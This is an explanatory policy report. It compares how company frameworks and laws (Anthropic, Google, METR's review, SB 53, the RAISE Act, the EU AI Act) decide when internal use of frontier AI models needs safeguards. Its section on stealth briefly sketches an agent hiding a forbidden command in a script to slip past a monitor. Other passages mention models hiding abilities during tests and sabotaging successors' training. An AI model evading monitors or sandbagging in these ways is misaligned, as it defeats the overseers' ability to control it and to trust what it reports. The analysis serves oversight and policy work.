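Research ability is hard to measure, and the company that measures it would also have to act on the result. Anthropic writes in its policy that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. Some frameworks and laws already use other triggers, based on what a model can access, how well it can evade oversight, how much computing power its training used or how much revenue its developer has.

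### Reliance and access

Anthropic's entry on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings applies when reliance on a system, its access, and its moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge together make catastrophic sabotage plausible. For now, Anthropic expects this to matter most inside the major AI companies, where a system could manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety.

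Reliance and access depend on how the company uses the model rather than on the model itself. A model that drafts press releases might fall outside the entry, then come under it once an engineer lets it merge changes into the training code. The company can revoke that permission, but it can't easily make a model worse at research.

This makes the trigger fairly easy to check. An auditor could ask for a list of every agent that can write to the training code, the monitoring logs or the password store, and compare it with the company's access-control records. That is much less work than estimating how fast AI progress has become. But this requires the company to know what its agents can access, and it may not. Anthropic's August Risk Report includes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, which Mowshowitz discusses.

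The amount of review work depends on how narrowly a company defines a sensitive asset. Suppose it uses agents for 500 purposes, 20 of which involve such assets, and each review takes one person three days. Reviewing all 500 would take 1,500 working days, while reviewing only the 20 would take 60.

Anthropic attaches a light duty to this trigger. It promises that its Risk Reports will describe its systems' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the overall level of risk. It only recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems won't carry out such sabotage, though it expects to keep meeting that standard itself. It has in mind evidence such as code review, internal barriers that limit what any one model can reach, and tests showing that a model couldn't do irreversible damage unnoticed.

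### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's argument in the August Risk Report consists of eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they probably couldn't do much harm unnoticed. Most of the others deal with misalignment that Anthropic knows about, misalignment that might appear only in certain contexts, and undetected misalignment that might affect everything a model does.

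Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that is both pervasive and undiscovered. If a model did, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. For the other kinds of misalignment, it thinks catastrophic harm from customers' use is unlikely compared with harm from its own use.

METR published its assessment of this argument on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report came nowhere near confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out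 of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the models' limits, which each new generation reduces. Once a model is good at acting covertly, Anthropic will need much better monitoring or much better evidence about the model's goals, and METR had doubts about both.

The review was relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed some wording after Anthropic's feedback but none of its conclusions. Anthropic's policy hadn't required the review, because mandatory outside review depends on the research threshold.

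### Stealth and situational awareness

A model reaches Google's lower threshold when it has enough stealth and situational awareness that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting the model is running in.

For example, an agent might work out that a monitor checks only the commands the agent runs directly, and then hide a forbidden command in a script that another program runs. The agent would need situational awareness to notice the gap and stealth to exploit it.

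This wording puts the burden of proof on Google, which has to act unless it can rule out the danger. Google's acceleration level does the reverse, because it applies only once progress has sped up. Google can also test for stealth before anyone gives the model work to do, but a model capable of stealth might recognise the test and hide its abilities.

Google's duties at this threshold are weaker than at its research levels:

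| | Stealth and situational awareness | Research levels |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that Google must guard against | Significant | Severe |
| Alert threshold set below it | Not required | Required |
| Approval of high-risk internal use | Based on a risk assessment | Based on a risk assessment and a safety case |
| Approval without effective safeguards | Possible if the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies | Not provided for |
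| Recommended security for the weights | No set level | Level 3 or 4 |
| Informing governments of a serious unmitigated risk | Not covered | Google "aims to" do so |

The row on approval requires some interpretation. For the stealth threshold itself, Google mentions only periodic risk assessments, which must take account of high-risk internal deployments. If Google finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). But Google's general process for all its research and misalignment thresholds also requires a governance body to accept the remaining risk before a high-risk internal deployment begins. So Google seems to require approval at the stealth threshold too, but without a safety case.

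The exception for harmless tendencies could be large. It lets Google rely on evidence that a model has no inclination to cause harm. METR found that kind of evidence unconvincing at Anthropic.

### What the laws depend on

The laws that cover internal use don't wait for a model to reach a research threshold.

| Law | What brings the duty into force | What the company reports about internal use | Who receives it |
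|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Computing power and company size | A summary of catastrophic risk every quarter, and critical incidents within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Computing power, company size and a link to New York | A summary of catastrophic risk every quarter, and critical incidents within 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
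| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Computing power and systemic risk, if the Act applies | A general safety framework, and serious incidents | The EU's AI Office |

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its duties on internal use apply to developers of such models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A regulator can establish training compute and revenue without deciding how dangerous a model is.

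These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also review their assessments when they decide to release a model or "use it extensively internally", as Kwon and Casper explain.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The law therefore covers a hacking agent that a threshold based on AI research capability would miss.

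The RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions. It also requires large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York, so the state knows which companies it oversees. California has to identify those companies itself, but its law protects whistleblowers, which New York's does not.

Neither state defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. Extensive use may also have no clear start date. For example, according to Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), the company made several snapshots of the model available for provisional internal use late in training, and more staff took them up over time.

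The reports are also hard to verify, because regulators get summaries rather than the underlying test results. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable. But if the company classed each change as minor, it needn't disclose anything before its next quarterly summary.

Computing power also becomes a worse guide as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, as Stix and colleagues assume, a developer could match a model at California's limit a year later with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, a third of the limit. This won't matter much for the largest models, which keep getting larger, but it could for a smaller, cheaper model with access to sensitive systems.

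A company can also write a separate document to comply with the law. Anthropic has a compliance framework alongside its better-known policy, and Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that the framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, California could hold Anthropic to its general duties to plan and report, but probably not to specific limits on how its staff use a model.

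### Does the EU's AI Act cover internal use?

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's and applies to companies of any size. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

Pistillo points out that the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories therefore have to consider it, but they define their own risk tiers, so the Code doesn't set a level of research ability that triggers extra duties.

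According to Pistillo, it is an open question whether the Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally. The definition of putting an AI system into service supports coverage, because it includes supplying the system "for own use". This is less helpful for general-purpose models, because the relevant article mentions only placing them on the market. A recital (an explanatory passage that guides interpretation) partly fills this gap by treating a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think most internal models would qualify this way, since a company usually has to connect a model to tools and infrastructure before staff can use it.

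A company that wanted to avoid the Act could rely on two exclusions. One covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. The other covers systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that testing ends once the company puts a system to work, and that speeding up the development of a commercial product isn't purely scientific.

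If a court disagreed with them, the Act would have the opposite effect to the companies' frameworks. Google reviews internal use of a model because the model is good at AI research, whereas under the Act a model built only to do AI research might have the best claim to an exemption.

Location could matter too. If a company used a model only at its offices in California, the Act might not apply unless somebody in the EU used the model's output.

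Even if the Act applies, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to learn little about internal models. Companies must give the AI Office a detailed Model Report, with evaluation results, when they place a model on the market. For a model that stays internal, the office would mainly get the company's safety framework, which describes its procedures in general terms. But if the recital treats internal use as placing a model on the market, the detailed report is arguably due too.

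### Federal rules and the White House accord

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would require developers of very large models to hand over code, training data and weights on request, whether or not they release the models. But its main penalty is a ban on deployment, which it defines as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban would not cover internal use. Kwon and Casper note that a developer could use a powerful model internally for years, in breach of the law, without the government finding out.

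The White House accord of September 29, 2026 applies only to companies that sign it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". These include outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) also lists internal monitoring. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the six signatories.

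Basu calls the pact deliberately light-touch. It refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for a stricter federal regime later. The pact describes controls and audits so broadly that it is unclear whether they would limit how staff use unreleased models.

### A report for each new model, or on fixed dates

Maheshwari and colleagues propose a risk report for each substantially stronger or riskier internal model, in which the developer would have to argue that the model is safe to use. To keep the work manageable, they designed a single format for California, New York and the EU and would generally limit the report to the most capable or riskiest internal model.

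This trigger is easier to judge than a research threshold, but an unchanged model can become more dangerous if someone gives it the company's passwords. The proposal would cover this only if the company treated the new access as making the model riskier.

Assessments on fixed dates avoid the problem because they cover whatever the company is doing at the time. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), periodically assessing a whole company looks much more promising for misalignment than assessing one model when it goes on sale. METR had tried this with AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the four weeks from February 16 to March 16.

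Regular reports can also reveal old mistakes. In August, Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

Fixed dates can leave a new model in use for a long time without outside review. A model that staff first used on March 17 would have missed METR's assessment by a day, and if the next one came a year later, no outsider might examine the model until then.

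More frequent assessments would cost more, though probably not much by these companies' standards. METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic took roughly 28 weeks of one person's time. If an assessment of misalignment took as much work, assessing four companies every quarter would need about nine full-time people. Finding nine people with the right skills and no ties to the companies might be harder than paying them.

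METR's assessments have so far depended on the companies' consent. The advocacy newsletter *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* calls on Congress to require periodic assessments, with access to internal models and confidential records. The companies would have no right to approve the final report. Nuclear regulation is stricter still. Kwon and Casper note that US inspectors work at the plants and see monitoring data in real time.

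### One hacking agent under every trigger

Suppose a company with billions of dollars in revenue trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. The model is excellent at hacking but no better at AI research than a competent junior engineer, and the company doesn't plan to release it. On February 1, the security team connects it to the whole internal network, including stored passwords, the training code and the monitoring logs, so it can find and fix weaknesses by itself.

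The table applies each rule as though it covered this company.

| Trigger | Does it apply? | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Research thresholds | No | Nothing |
| Google's cyber threshold | Yes | Secure the weights, but not review the internal use |
| OpenAI's High level for hacking | Yes, although OpenAI also looks for long-range autonomy | Apply safeguards against misalignment if the deployment is large-scale |
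| Anthropic's high-stakes entry | Probably | Analyse the model publicly if it is significantly riskier than earlier ones |
| Google's stealth threshold | Yes, if the model can evade basic oversight | Get approval, based on a risk assessment, before the work starts |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes, if the use is extensive and, for the RAISE Act, has a link to New York | Review the risk and include it in a confidential quarterly summary |
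| EU AI Act and Code | Disputed | Follow its own safety framework and report serious incidents |
| White House accord | Unclear, because its terms are so general | Accept controls and audits, which may not cover internal use |
| Maheshwari and colleagues' proposal | Yes | Write a report arguing that the use is safe |
| Assessment on fixed dates | Yes | Open its records at the next assessment |

Google's stealth threshold is the most useful here, because it requires someone to approve the work before February 1. OpenAI's rule could also require safeguards from the start, but one security team might not count as a large-scale deployment. A regulator in California might first read about the agent in a summary at the end of March, two months after the agent got the passwords. Under Anthropic's policy, the public might not learn about the agent until summer, unless the company decided sooner that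 the model was significantly riskier than its predecessors.

Small changes to the case affect the triggers differently. If the company had used 5 × 10^25 operations to train a model equally good at hacking, the two state laws would no longer cover it, although the danger would be the same. If the model could not evade monitoring, Google's stealth threshold would no longer apply, even though an agent with every password could still do serious damage before anyone stopped it.

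The security team might let the agent read a copy of the network's settings and suggest repairs, but give it no passwords and no way to change anything. Anthropic's entry would probably no longer apply, because the agent would have lost most of its access to sensitive assets. The danger would also be lower in this case. The state laws would still treat the agent the same way if the company kept using it extensively.
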